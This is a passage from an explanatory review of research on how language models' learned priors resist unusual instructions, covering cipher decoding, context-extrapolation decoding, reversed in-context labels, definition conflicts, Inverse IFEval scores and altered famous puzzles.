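- Task probability is how often a task appears in the training text. Decoding a shift of 13 letters is a common task, while decoding a shift of 2 is rare.
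- Output probability is how likely the correct answer is as a piece of text.
- Input probability is how likely the text in the question is.

To vary the second and third, they took 100 sentences from a news site and made two altered versions of each. In the medium-probability version, they replaced some words with unlikely ones of the same length, so "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" In the low-probability version, they shuffled all the words except the first and last.

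GPT-4 decoded the shift-13 cipher correctly 51 per cent of the time when the answer was a probable sentence and 13 per cent of the time when it was an improbable one, although the decoding method was the same in both cases. Spelling was not the main obstacle, since GPT-4 spelled 99.9 per cent of words correctly in a separate test.

The Bayesian argument from the fairy-tale example applies here, with the coded letters in place of the request. Suppose the model estimates the fit between the letters and the correct sentence as 0.9 and, because it decodes imperfectly, the fit with a wrong sentence as 0.001. If the wrong sentence is 10,000 times as probable in English as the correct one, the model favors it by about 11 to 1.

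Only some of the errors look like a pull toward more common text. GPT-4 decoded "Sorry, Annathon writes to our Copyright Users" as "Sorry, Annabeth writes to our Prophetic Users". "Annabeth" is a more common name than "Annathon", but "Prophetic Users" is hardly more common than "Copyright Users", so poor decoding must also play a part.

McCoy and colleagues expected input probability to matter less than output probability, because an unusual input causes trouble mainly when the model needs practice with that particular text. An unusual output does so whenever the model is unsure of the answer. When GPT-4 had to encode sentences in the cipher, its accuracy was 21 per cent for probable inputs and 11 per cent for improbable ones. GPT-3.5 showed no significant effect of input probability on this task.

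McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) returned to the question with OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* They found that o1 was much better at rare tasks than earlier models. It scored 100 per cent at forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9 per cent at the rarer task of using the second letters, on which the earlier models had done much worse.

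Even so, o1's accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable answers to 92 per cent for the most probable. On acronyms, o1 scored nearly the same on the common and rare versions but used far more reasoning tokens on the rare one. When the researchers made a sorting task harder by using only words that begin with "i", o1 did better at alphabetical order than at the reverse.

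McCoy and colleagues suggest two possible causes. The prior may affect the text of the reasoning as the model writes it, or it may make some lines of reasoning seem more plausible because they lead to a likely answer. A program that does the decoding would avoid both problems, because its output does not depend on how probable the decoded text is.

### Giving an instruction more weight

If the prior outweighs an instruction, one remedy is to increase the instruction's weight during generation. Douglas, Draguns and Gavenčiak (2024), in *Mitigating the Problem of Strong Priors in LMs with Context Extrapolation*, do this without retraining the model. For each token, the software runs the model once with the full prompt and once with a weakened prompt, which usually leaves out the instruction. It then combines the two scores for each possible token:

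new score = L_O + α × (L_O − L_W)

L_O is the score with the original prompt, L_W is the score with the weakened prompt, and α sets the strength of the adjustment, with no adjustment when α is zero.

In the paper's example, GPT-2 has to write the alphabet without the letter H and has reached G. The scores for the two prompts and for α = 4 come from the paper, and the scores for α = 1 and α = 2 follow from the formula. The last column treats H and I as the only two options.

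| Prompt or combination | Score for H | Score for I | Probability of I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction removed | −68.1 | −73.8 | 0.3% |
| Full prompt | −74.8 | −77.8 | 5% |
| Combined, α = 1 | −81.5 | −81.8 | 43% |
| Combined, α = 2 | −88.2 | −85.8 | 92% |
| Combined, α = 4 | −101.6 | −93.8 | over 99.9% |

With the full prompt, H is still more likely than I, but by a smaller margin than with the weakened prompt. The formula extends that change until I becomes more likely than H.

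This is the odds model in another form. Without the instruction, the log-odds of I are −5.7. The instruction raises them by 2.7, to −3.0. Context extrapolation multiplies the instruction's contribution by 1 + α, so the result is

log-odds of I = −5.7 + (1 + α) × 2.7

At α = 4, the instruction counts five times, and the log-odds rise to 7.8. The method can only help if the instruction already moves the probabilities in the right direction, because the formula also amplifies the effect of a misinterpreted instruction.

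Douglas and colleagues tested eleven models on Redefine, Pattern Match Suppression, Prompt Injection and a new set of tasks with altered sequences. With α = 2, results improved in 41 of 44 combinations of model and task. The median relative increase in completed tasks was 40 per cent. The paper gives conflicting figures for the average gain, but its individual results average about 15 percentage points.

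The effect varied widely. On Pattern Match Suppression, a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters went from 4 to 47 per cent, while GPT-3.5 fell from 29 to 24 per cent. Raising α above 2 often made results worse on Redefine and Prompt Injection. The method also requires access to token scores and doubles the number of runs.

The researchers expected a strong prior to cause failures in all four tasks, and they did not check whether the method harms ordinary text. It might, because *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) later noted that too much contrast can disrupt the output when the context and the prior already agree.

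*Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (2026) criticizes a related method for fixing its strength, α, and instead adjusts the strength to the degree of conflict. This would matter in a long story with an unusual ending, because most of its words have little to do with the ending.

### From one word to a long document

A two-option test cannot show whether a model's errors tend toward the usual answer, because that is the only wrong answer available. If a model would have written "sad" where the user requested "heavy", the test still records a choice between "heavy" and "fonder". Scores well below the about 50 per cent expected from random guessing do suggest a systematic pull toward the usual answer. The proverb test gives better evidence on this point because its wrong answers can vary.

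The failure rates also do not apply to instructions that conflict with genre conventions. Suppose an instruction has a weight of 2,000 and only one in a million texts in the training data replaces "fonder" with the requested word. Compliance under the odds model is then 0.2 per cent. With the same weight, compliance was 91 per cent for the detective story, whose unusual ending had a prior share of 1 in 200. A language model could therefore fail almost every test with a famous quotation and still follow most unusual requests about plot.

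One-word tests also make it hard for the model to depart from familiar text. Memo Trap supplies the opening of a famous sentence and leaves only the end to fill in. A model asked for an original story has more freedom to avoid the familiar text altogether.

*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) compared how readily models recite memorized text under different kinds of prompt, using prompts that supply the opening words of a training document as the baseline. For a model called Comma, the propensity to produce memorized spans of at least 50 tokens, relative to that baseline, was only 0.07 under generic instructions and 0.13 under specific ones.

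But a long output can itself create points where the instruction is harder to follow. Douglas and colleagues report that GPT-4, asked to list the numbers up to 30 except multiples of 13, left out 13 but included 26. They also asked an older OpenAI model to continue the alphabet from T while skipping the next letter, U. The model gave U a probability of 0.98 when the prompt included the earlier letters P, Q, R and S, and 0.54 when it didn't.

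The instruction was the same in both prompts, so the preceding run of letters made the usual continuation much harder to override. If genre conventions work similarly, each conventional passage a model writes could make the next one more likely. The effect may be much weaker in a story, though, because a story can continue in many ways, while a run of the alphabet has only one usual next letter.

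## Tests in which examples contradict the usual meaning of labels

A user can also show a model an unusual rule through solved examples in the prompt, without stating the rule. The model picks up the task from these examples with no change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. The examples in the prompt below reverse the usual labels for film reviews.

| Review | Label |
|---|---|
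| A warm, funny film with a superb cast. | negative |
| Two dull hours and a plot that makes no sense. | positive |
| The best thriller I have seen in years. | negative |
| Wooden acting and stale jokes. | positive |
| I left the cinema smiling. | ? |

A model that follows the examples will label the last review "negative", while one that goes by the ordinary meaning of the words will label it "positive". If the examples had their usual labels, both would answer "positive", and a researcher could not tell them apart.

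Some researchers score the answers against the ordinary labels. A model that ignores the reversal then scores as well as usual, and one that guesses scores about 50 per cent. A model that flips (adopts the reversed rule) scores well below that. For example, a model that normally judges 80 per cent of reviews correctly would score 20 per cent if it reversed every answer. Other researchers score against the reversed labels, so a high score means the model flipped.

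In the odds model, a few examples should be enough. Suppose the odds start at a million to one against the reversed rule, and each example fits that rule 19 times as well as the ordinary one. Four examples multiply the odds by about 130,000, which falls short, but a fifth brings them to about 2.5 to 1 in favor. But real models discount repeated evidence, as Bigelow and colleagues found with their personas. If 25 examples count only as much as five independent ones, the model needs all 25 to favor the reversed rule.

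Bigelow and colleagues also tested the model on sentences from financial news, giving each of the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" a different meaning from its usual one. The model needed substantially more examples to learn the new meanings than to adopt a persona.

### Recognizing a task and learning one

Early results suggested that models hardly used the labels. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested models of up to 175 billion parameters on 26 datasets, giving them 16 examples with randomly chosen labels. Random labels lowered performance by only 0 to 5 percentage points compared with correct ones.

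Other parts of the examples mattered more. Performance usually fell by 3 to 16 points when the researchers replaced the example texts with unrelated sentences. It fell by 5 to 16 points when they replaced the labels with random English words and the model had to produce the label itself. The examples seem to have helped mainly by showing the kind of text to expect, the possible answers and the format.

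This doesn't show that a model would resist a consistent reversal. With two possible labels, about half of randomly assigned labels are correct, so the examples support the ordinary rule and the reversed rule about equally, and the model is right to rely on its prior.

Min and colleagues also tried examples in which every label was wrong, which reverses the labels when there are only two. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, lost nearly 10 points on classification but still did better than with no examples.

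*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) separates two abilities that could explain such results. In task recognition, the model uses the examples only to identify a familiar task, then answers from what it learned in pretraining. In task learning, it learns a new rule from how the examples pair texts with labels.

They measured task recognition by giving the examples random labels. To measure task learning, they removed the instructions and replaced the labels with arbitrary symbols, such as 0 and 1. They also changed which symbol stood for which label from prompt to prompt. Even a GPT-3 model with 350 million parameters could recognize tasks, scoring about 10 points above guessing with eight examples. This ability barely improved with larger models or more examples, while task learning improved with both. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT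 models did as well with arbitrary symbols as with ordinary labels.

The two abilities are not fully separate. A model that learns from the examples that 0 means a favorable review still uses what it learned about favorable reviews in pretraining, and Pan and colleagues accept that this could count as an advanced form of task recognition. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that the two abilities compete during pretraining, and that stronger competition went with worse in-context learning.

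Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, disputed the claim that labels matter little. They measured the probabilities that models gave to each label, because a model can become much less sure of an answer without changing it. When a model had been doing better than guessing, random labels almost always made its probabilities worse, and the effect grew with the number of examples. They also asked models to identify which of two people had written a series of private messages. No training text could have contained the answers, yet nearly all the models did better than chance.

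### Larger models flip more readily

*Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023) reversed the labels in six two-label tasks, with 32 examples in each prompt, and scored the answers against the ordinary labels. Small models changed little even when every example was reversed. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3 per cent with correct examples to 22.5 per cent with reversed ones, so it was mostly following the examples. Google's PaLM base models went as low as 31 per cent. The original GPT-3 models fell only to about 50 per cent, so the examples weakened the models' prior without reversing it.

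A second experiment replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", which have no usual meaning for the model to suppress. Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. On a task that involved judging whether one sentence follows from another, only the largest PaLM model, with 540 billion parameters, did better than guessing. Models generally did better with these labels than with reversed ones, apparently because a new rule is easier to learn when it doesn't contradict an old one.

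The effect of size is the opposite of what McKenzie and colleagues found with famous quotations, where larger models complied less often. The odds model can explain both results if, as models get larger, the weight of 32 consistent examples grows faster than the prior and the weight of a single instruction grows more slowly than the prior. Having examples may matter as much as the type of conflict, since a single solved example stopped performance from declining with size on several of the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks.

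*Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) repeated the test with 16 examples on base models and chat models, and the larger ones again followed reversed labels more readily. The paper describes this as greater sensitivity to noise, and a model that picks up an unusual rule from a user's examples will also pick up mistakes in them.

Kossen and colleagues disputed the claims that the largest models fully overcome their priors and that small ones cannot respond to reversed labels at all. The models they tested, which had 7 to 70 billion parameters, followed reversed labels more often than chance, but their predictions remained less certain than with ordinary labels. This gap levelled off instead of closing as the researchers added examples. Telling the model about the reversal helped only when there were few examples.

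### Instruction tuning and symbol tuning

Lu and colleagues compared PaLM with Flan-PaLM, the same model after instruction tuning. With "foo" and "bar" as labels, the 8-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM beat its base model by 9.6 points. With reversed labels, no Flan-PaLM model scored below 50 per cent, so none followed the reversed labels more often than the usual ones. Instruction tuning had improved the models' ability to learn a rule from examples, but had apparently strengthened their reliance on the ordinary meaning of the labels even more.

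This may not be true of instruction tuning in general. The best model at flipping, text-davinci-002, belongs to InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. Lu and colleagues left this family out of their comparison of models before and after instruction tuning because they couldn't tell how else those models differed from GPT-3.

Instruction tuning might have this effect partly because the examples in its prompts are often redundant. If a prompt asks whether a review is positive or negative, the model can answer correctly without using the examples. Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, designed a further stage of training to remove this shortcut. They took 22 datasets, deleted the instructions and replaced the labels with arbitrary ones, drawn from about 30,000 words, numbers and strings of letters.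 The model could then work out the task only from the examples.

This training used no reversed labels, but it should still help with them because it teaches the model to treat a label as a symbol whose meaning depends on the prompt. When answers were scored against the reversed labels, the training raised Flan-PaLM's accuracy by 26.5 points at 8 billion parameters, 33.7 at 62 billion and 34.0 at 540 billion.

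These gains are large because the models started far below 50 per cent. Symbol tuning brought average accuracy back to about the level of the base models, or slightly above it, which was still not significantly better than guessing, although the models followed the flipped labels on some datasets. They did so more often when the training mix contained a higher proportion of symbol data.

In the smallest model, this came with a drop in accuracy on ordinary tasks, from 63.9 to 57.6 per cent, when the prompt included both instructions and normal labels. The largest model's accuracy rose from 82.2 to 84.4 per cent.

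A more direct approach is to train the model on the reversed task itself. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) used a task in which the model decides whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, but must answer "no" when it does and "yes" when it doesn't. Models performed poorly with only examples in the prompt, and significantly better after training on the task.

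### An override rate of zero

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) makes the strongest claim that examples cannot reverse a label's meaning. The paper tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight tasks, using up to eight examples per prompt. It describes label meanings as "semantic anchors" that pretraining fixes in place and a few examples cannot move. As evidence, it reports a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, meaning that by this measure the examples never overcame the prior.

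But this override rate would be zero for any model, even one that flipped every label. It counts an answer only if it matches both the true label and the reversed one. For a favorable review, the true label is POS and the reversed label is NEG, so no answer can match both.

The paper's figure for "prompt alignment", the share of answers that match the reversed labels, is more informative. After eight reversed examples, an instruction-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters gave the reversed label for 52.6 per cent of film reviews in one dataset and 51.6 per cent in another. Without examples, it labelled more than 90 per cent of the reviews in each dataset correctly. The examples therefore moved the model from usually giving the ordinary label to giving the two labels about equally often, much like the original GPT-3 models in the test by Lu and colleagues.

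More reversed examples might have had a larger effect. One reduced accuracy on the review tasks by 5 to 10 points, and eight reduced it by more than 40, with no sign of levelling off. The prompts also told the model to classify each review's sentiment as POS or NEG. A model that labeled a favorable review POS was therefore following the written instruction but not the examples, so the examples conflicted with an instruction as well as with the model's prior.

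When the model had to decide whether two questions had the same meaning, examples with reversed labels raised its accuracy, measured against the correct labels, from 40.6 to 71.6 per cent. Correctly labelled examples raised it to 78.4 per cent. This illustrates task recognition, since the model evidently learned something useful about the task from examples whose labels were all wrong.

Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, found that even models of about 1 billion parameters can learn something from consistently changed labels. They gave the models up to 32 examples and scored the answers against the new labels. Every model scored higher with examples than without. The score without examples is likely to be low, however, because a model that already knows the task will give the ordinary answers. The improvement shows that the examples had an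 effect, but the models may still have been far from consistently using the new labels.

### Hundreds or thousands of examples

Models can now take much longer prompts, so researchers can test whether a large number of examples can override the usual meanings of labels. Agarwal, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro up to 8,192 examples in a single prompt. On the financial news task, a few examples were not enough, but with many, the model's accuracy on the changed labels approached its accuracy on the original ones.

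This result may be compatible with the lasting gap that Kossen and colleagues found, because the two studies measured different things. A model can give the right answer almost every time and still assign it a lower probability than it would with the usual labels. Kossen and colleagues also used older models and much shorter prompts, so their curves may have levelled off only temporarily. At least for labels, a model's failure to flip its answers after eight or 32 examples doesn't show that the prior can't be overcome.

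### Definitions that differ from the model's own

Users usually explain an unusual rule in words. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) studied what happens when a written definition of a concept differs from how the model would otherwise apply it. They had models label large collections of texts, mostly for toxic language. One dataset might count any disruptive behavior in a game as toxic, while another counts only attacks on people for their race, religion or gender.

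The researchers first gave nine models only the name of the task and had each label 1,000 posts per dataset. They then added the dataset's definition, four solved examples or both, and also tried software-optimized prompts. The models ranged from 7 to 671 billion parameters, and none was a reasoning model. Each model also rated its confidence in every answer from 0 to 100.

The added material corrected only 34.8 per cent of the models' initial errors. The correction rate was highest, at 51.8 per cent, when the model had been moderately confident (60 to 70), and fell to 20.8 per cent when its confidence had been above 90. Casanova and colleagues call this tendency of confident errors to resist correction "decision stickiness". Larger models were not consistently easier to correct. Mistral-Small, with 24 billion parameters, had the highest correction rate at 44.2 per cent, and Qwen-2.5, with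 72 billion, had the lowest at 27.8 per cent.

The extra material in the new prompts also did harm, apparently turning roughly 50 correct answers in every 1,000 posts into wrong ones. About 80 per cent of the initial answers were correct, so 1,000 posts would include about 200 errors, and correcting 34.8 per cent of them would fix about 70. Yet average accuracy rose by only about 2 points at best, or 20 posts.

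In a separate test, the researchers tried to correct errors over three turns of conversation, adding examples, then the definition, and finally a request to reconsider. The share of corrected errors rose from 7.5 per cent after the first turn to 18.7 per cent after the third. Among high-confidence errors, the share reached only 8.5 per cent.

To find out whether the models' own concepts were responsible, Casanova and colleagues asked each model to explain in its own words what makes content toxic, then measured how similar the explanation was to each dataset's definition. Models with a closer match tended to be more accurate on that dataset (a correlation of 0.41 after allowing for differences between datasets). Models that were better at reproducing the posts from memory did not tend to be more accurate. These results fit a conflict between the model's concept of toxicity and the dataset's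 definition better than a conflict caused by memorized text, although a correlation cannot show that the mismatch caused the errors.

The models did respond to definitions, even wrong ones. Narrow definitions of hate speech from other datasets made them flag too few posts, by 7 to 12 percentage points, and the broadest definitions made them flag too many, by 9 to 13 points. Their average confidence stayed between 85 and 91 whether the definition was right or wrong, so a user could not rely on it to detect a wrong one.

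An "error" in this study is a disagreement with the dataset's label, and some posts are ambiguous or have doubtful labels, so the low correction rate doesn't mean that models ignored two-thirds of what they read. One wrong definition led to slightly higher accuracy than the correct one, 82.6 against 82.0 per cent. Casanova and colleagues also note that all their models were instruction-tuned, so they cannot tell which stage of training produced the models' concepts, or distinguish a limit on ability from the effects of deliberate safety training.

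### From labels to long text

Like the altered quotations, reversed labels probably conflict with a much stronger prior than most unusual plot requests do. But label tests are easier in another way, because the model gets many consistent examples and has to apply the rule to only one word. A user who wants an unusual story rarely has even one example of it, and long examples quickly fill the context window. At about 2,700 tokens each, 500 stories would take 1.35 million tokens, while Gemini 1.5 Pro could accept only one million when Agarwal and colleagues tested it.

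More examples don't always improve longer outputs either. When Agarwal and colleagues had the model summarize news articles, quality on one dataset improved until the prompt had about 50 examples, then declined. With many examples, some summaries contained invented dates and times, even though the summaries in the prompt had none. On a second dataset, quality generally kept improving.

The order of the examples also matters. When Kossen and colleagues gave models equal numbers of ordinary and reversed examples in different orders, the answers leaned toward whichever kind came last. In a long output, the most recent text is the model's own rather than the user's examples.

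The annotation study is closer to what people ask for in long documents. A request for a "neutral" report or a "bleak" ending depends on the model's own idea of those words, and a definition may shift that idea only partly. But unlike a label, which is either right or wrong, a report can be neutral in most paragraphs but not in others. Casanova and colleagues caution that open-ended tasks may fail in other ways.

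If models still read familiar words in their usual sense, avoiding those words might help. Models learned the labels "foo" and "bar" more easily than reversed labels, so a user who wants an unusual detective story might get better results by describing its events in order without calling it a detective story. None of these experiments tested this on long text. A fair test would give a model the same plot requirements with and without the name of the genre, and count how often the stories from each prompt end in the usual way.

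## Instructions that go against the usual form of an answer

Chat assistants have habits, such as giving advice as a list, spelling words correctly and trying to get the facts right. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can drop such habits on request. The name refers to IFEval, an older benchmark of ordinary instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words.

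The newer benchmark has 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese. To create it, the researchers listed the conventions people follow when writing sample answers for instruction tuning, then reversed them to get eight kinds of question.

| Kind | Example | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Question correction | A multiple-choice sum whose answer, 1,520, is not among the options | Pick an option |
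| Intentional flaws | Three sentences with one, two and three typing errors | Correct spelling |
| Code without comments | A database command with no comments | Commented code |
| Unusual formatting | Ten tips on building a good physique, without a list or paragraph breaks | A list |
| Deliberately wrong answers | Ten easy questions, only five to be answered correctly | Ten correct answers |
| Misleadingly familiar problems | Two people run a 400-metre path at different speeds; how far does each run? | A calculation with the speeds |
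| Changing instructions | Several questions that the user withdraws, then one about triangles | Answers to withdrawn questions |
| Answering from a false text | Who wrote *The Hound of the Baskervilles*, according to a passage that credits H. G. Wells? | Arthur Conan Doyle |

The sum and the running problem contain no unusual instruction. A model that fails them has misjudged an ordinary question, so these failures are not strictly overrides. The other six kinds of question state what the user wants. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that people often make such requests, and they compare the questions to those in an IQ test, which nobody meets in daily life either.

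Other language models judged the answers. At first their verdicts were 88 per cent accurate against scores checked by human experts. Accuracy rose to 98 per cent after the researchers picked the best judge for each kind of question and gave it more detailed guidance.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

The table shows selected scores on the English questions, as percentages.

| Model | All eight kinds | Question correction | Unusual formatting | Deliberately wrong answers |
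|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, high effort | 75.7 | 56.7 | 68.4 | 78.9 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 73.7 | 60.0 | 72.7 | 75.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 64.6 | 65.9 | 71.7 | 32.6 |
| Qwen3-235B with reasoning | 54.2 | 5.9 | 57.9 | 58.4 |
| Qwen3-235B without reasoning | 40.3 | 34.8 | 21.7 | 21.9 |

Models that followed ordinary instructions well did not always score well on Inverse IFEval. Qwen3-235B without reasoning ranked 5th on IFEval but 15th on Inverse IFEval, although o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini were near the top of both. The eight kinds of instruction also seem to measure more than one ability. GPT-OSS-120B had the best English score on question correction but one of the weaker ones on deliberately wrong answers.

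Scores had improved only a little by early 2026. *Seed2.0*, a results page from ByteDance Seed, which helped create the benchmark, gives 80.9 for Gemini 3 Flash, 79.6 for Gemini 3 Pro and 78.9 for ByteDance's own Seed2.0 Pro. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 72.4 and GPT-5.2 72.3, slightly below GPT-5's earlier results, though the test settings may have differed.

The models can usually produce the requested answer if they are sampled enough times. When Zhang and colleagues sampled 32 answers per question and kept the best, four of five models scored close to 90 or higher. This measure is generous, because a model that gets a question right only 7 per cent of the time has a 90 per cent chance of at least one success in 32 attempts. Still, the result suggests that the requested answers are often improbable for these models but not impossible, as the odds model would predict.

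All 22 models in the English results did better at leaving comments out of code than at avoiding lists and paragraph breaks. Qwen3-235B without reasoning scored 85.4 on the first and 21.7 on the second. This may be because code without comments is common on the internet, while ten tips in one unbroken paragraph are rare. But nobody measured how common either form is in the training text, and the two tasks may also differ in difficulty.

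### What the wrong answers look like

If a model fails because of its default, its wrong answers should look like the default, and some published examples do. Doubao 1.6, told to get only one of five easy questions right, answered all five correctly. GPT-OSS-120B, told to describe 23 high-protein foods without bullet points, wrote a numbered list, though it might have taken the instruction literally, since numbers aren't bullets. Claude Opus 4, given a physics problem that stated a car's weight as 1,500 kilograms and then asked for the weight, calculated a weight of about 91 kilograms.

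Not all the errors were shifts toward typical text. Claude Opus 4 put four typing errors in a sentence that should have had three, which is further from normal spelling than the user wanted. When asked to add the letter "b" to the end of every word, it missed some words and put extra letters in the middle of others. The missed words fit a pull toward normal spelling, but the misplaced letters look more like trouble with handling individual letters. Zhang and colleagues published only a few such examples, so we can't tell from them what share of all the failures were shifts toward typical text.

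The researchers blame instruction tuning, because its sample answers follow the conventions that the test questions reverse. This is plausible, but they tested only post-trained models, so the results don't isolate the cause. A base model might also number its tips, since many web pages do.

### When two instructions conflict

A model's preferences also show when two of its instructions conflict. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2026) combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of contradictory requirements, such as at least ten sentences and fewer than five. They put one requirement in the system message, where developers set general rules, and the other in the user's message. The system message is supposed to take priority.

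The six models met a single requirement 75 to 91 per cent of the time. When requirements conflicted, they followed the system message in only 10 to 46 per cent of cases on average, depending on the model.

To see what the models preferred, the researchers also put both requirements in the user's message without ranking them, and averaged over the two possible orders. They calculated

bias = (A − B) ÷ (A + B)

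where A and B are the shares of outputs that satisfy each requirement. If a model wrote at least ten sentences in 60 per cent of cases and fewer than five in 20 per cent, its bias would be 0.5 toward the longer text. Zero means no preference, and 1 means that the model always chose the same side whenever it met either requirement.

All six models were biased toward lowercase over capitals, more sentences over fewer, and leaving out the words "awesome" and "need" over including them. Geng and colleagues suggest that such shared biases might come from pretraining, where lowercase text is far more common than text in capitals. However, text with no capital letters is also unusual, and leaving a word out is easier than fitting it in.

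Other preferences varied from model to model. One Qwen model strongly favored answers of under 50 words, while a small Llama model favored more than 300. The choice between English and French also varied, although a simple pull toward typical text should favor English whenever the prompt is in English.

These preferences would be stronger evidence of a default if the study had also tested each model with neither requirement. Its baselines had either one requirement or both. A model might write twelve sentences because that is its usual length, or because an instruction to write more is easier for it to follow than an instruction to write less.

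The wording of an instruction mattered too. When the prompt attributed one requirement to 90 per cent of experts and the other to a minority, GPT-4o mini followed the majority in 78 per cent of the cases where it met exactly one requirement. The corresponding figure for the system message was 48 per cent. In the odds model, an attribution like this gives an instruction more weight without changing its content.

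### Famous problems with a changed condition

Sometimes an instruction conflicts with a familiar way of solving a problem. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) altered 84 mathematics problems and wrote 80 puzzles that look like famous ones but have trivial answers. In one puzzle, an attendant must find space for a car in a partly full garage with infinitely many spaces. The original puzzle, about a full hotel, requires moving every guest to another room, but here the attendant can use an empty space.

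The paper mainly compares similar models with and without long reasoning. It calls those without long reasoning "base" models, although they have had post-training. On the puzzles, reasoning lowered Qwen3-235B's accuracy from 64.5 to 38.0 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 73.3 to 52.8. It made almost no difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash (65.9 and 65.6). QwQ-32B scored 38.4 per cent, compared with 30.2 for the related model without long reasoning.

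Jang and colleagues prefer a different score, which counts only the runs where the first 15 paragraphs reflect the changed condition, to separate misreading a problem from ignoring it. But 15 paragraphs may cover all of a short answer and only the start of a long one, so the filter could exclude more of the wrong answers from models that don't reason at length. The plain accuracies above aren't affected by this filter.

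Misreading doesn't seem to be the main cause. With reasoning, the share of Qwen3-32B's puzzle runs that reflected the changed condition rose from 84 to 96 per cent, while its accuracy fell from 67.7 to 37.2. The researchers describe three ways in which a model goes wrong after taking in the condition:

- It considers so many interpretations that it abandons the straightforward one.
- It decides that the user made a mistake. Told that a pair of rabbits was "permanently infertile", one model took this to mean temporarily infertile and solved the famous problem about multiplying rabbits.
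- It uses only part of the prompt, often the last or most noticeable part.

These descriptions suggest that the errors lead toward the familiar solution. Jang and colleagues measured this by checking whether each paragraph of reasoning was closer to the solution of the original problem or the altered one. Accuracy held up until about 40 per cent of the paragraphs were closer to the original solution, then dropped sharply. In runs that ended in a wrong answer, the share of these paragraphs grew as the reasoning went on.

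This is better evidence than accuracy alone that the errors lean toward the original problems, but it isn't conclusive. The solution to an altered puzzle is often only a few sentences long, so any long calculation may look more like the original's solution. A simpler check would be to count how many wrong final answers were correct for the original problems.

Another weakness of the mathematics results is that some of the official answers are wrong. One sample problem asks for all real numbers x such that (x² + 2x + 1) ÷ (x² − 1) = 2. The official answer is 3 or −1, but −1 makes the denominator zero, so only 3 is correct. Another asks for the smallest positive value of (abc − def) ÷ ghi, where the letters are different digits from 1 to 9 and the first six are consecutive. The official answer is 1/36, but (1 × 5 × 6 − 2 × 3 × 4) ÷ (7 × 8 × 9) gives 1/84. A model that solves such problems correctly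 could be marked wrong, so the puzzles are the more reliable part of the study.

### Why reasoning can both help and hurt

Reasoning improved overall scores on Inverse IFEval but often lowered them on the altered problems. The text that reasoning adds to the context could explain both results. A note such as "no lists, so I'll use one paragraph" gives the instruction more weight, while starting to solve the famous version of the rabbit problem makes the famous answer more likely.

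Which of these happens probably depends on the request. Planning clearly helps when a model is asked to get five out of ten questions wrong, because it can work out the right answers and then change five of them. The garage puzzle requires no planning, since the model only has to treat the question as being as easy as it looks.

The detailed scores on Inverse IFEval support this explanation. In English, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scored 37 points higher than the non-reasoning version on deliberately wrong answers and 29 points lower on question correction. The pattern was the same in Chinese. In a similar problem about the weight of a cup, Claude Opus 4 calculated the right answer, 75 grams, and recognized in its reasoning that this wasn't among the options, but it still gave the usual kind of response, choosing 45 grams as a reasonable middle value.

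The two Qwen3 versions also had different post-training, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference. Not every reasoning model does badly at question correction, as o3 and GPT-5 both scored well above Qwen3-235B.

Limiting a model's reasoning isn't a general remedy either. Jang and colleagues cut off Qwen3-32B's reasoning at 2,000 tokens, which raised its accuracy on altered problems from the AIME, an American mathematics contest, from 29.6 to 51.5 per cent. The same limit lowered its accuracy on the original problems from 72.8 to 28.7 per cent. o4-mini, by contrast, did better on the altered problems at medium reasoning effort than at low. A user also may not know in advance whether a problem only looks familiar, and so whether a limit would help.

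Adding the most effective of three hints to the prompt raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the altered contest problems without lowering it on the originals. Even so, the model solved only 42.6 per cent of the altered problems.

### Forbidden words

The instructions in Memo Trap call for a particular unusual word. A user can also forbid the usual word, and Rana's *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) measured how often a model uses it anyway. The study gave a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters 2,500 prompts with one-word answers, such as "The capital of France is". The model received each prompt both with and without an instruction not to use the expected word.

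Rana calls the probability of the word without the ban its "semantic pressure". This is the same as the prior in the odds model. When the pressure was below 0.2, the model used the forbidden word in 5 per cent of its answers. The rate was 14 per cent for pressures between 0.2 and 0.4, about 21 or 22 per cent between 0.4 and 0.8, and 44 per cent above that. A fitted curve summarizes the 40,000 answers:

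chance of using the word = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(2.95 − 2.76 × pressure))

The instruction does fail more often when the prior is stronger, but the curve is much flatter than the odds model predicts for an instruction with a fixed weight. Raising the pressure from 0.1 to 0.9 multiplies the prior odds of the word by 81, so under that model the odds of a violation should rise by the same factor. On the fitted curve, they rise only about ninefold. Individual prompts also varied widely around the curve.

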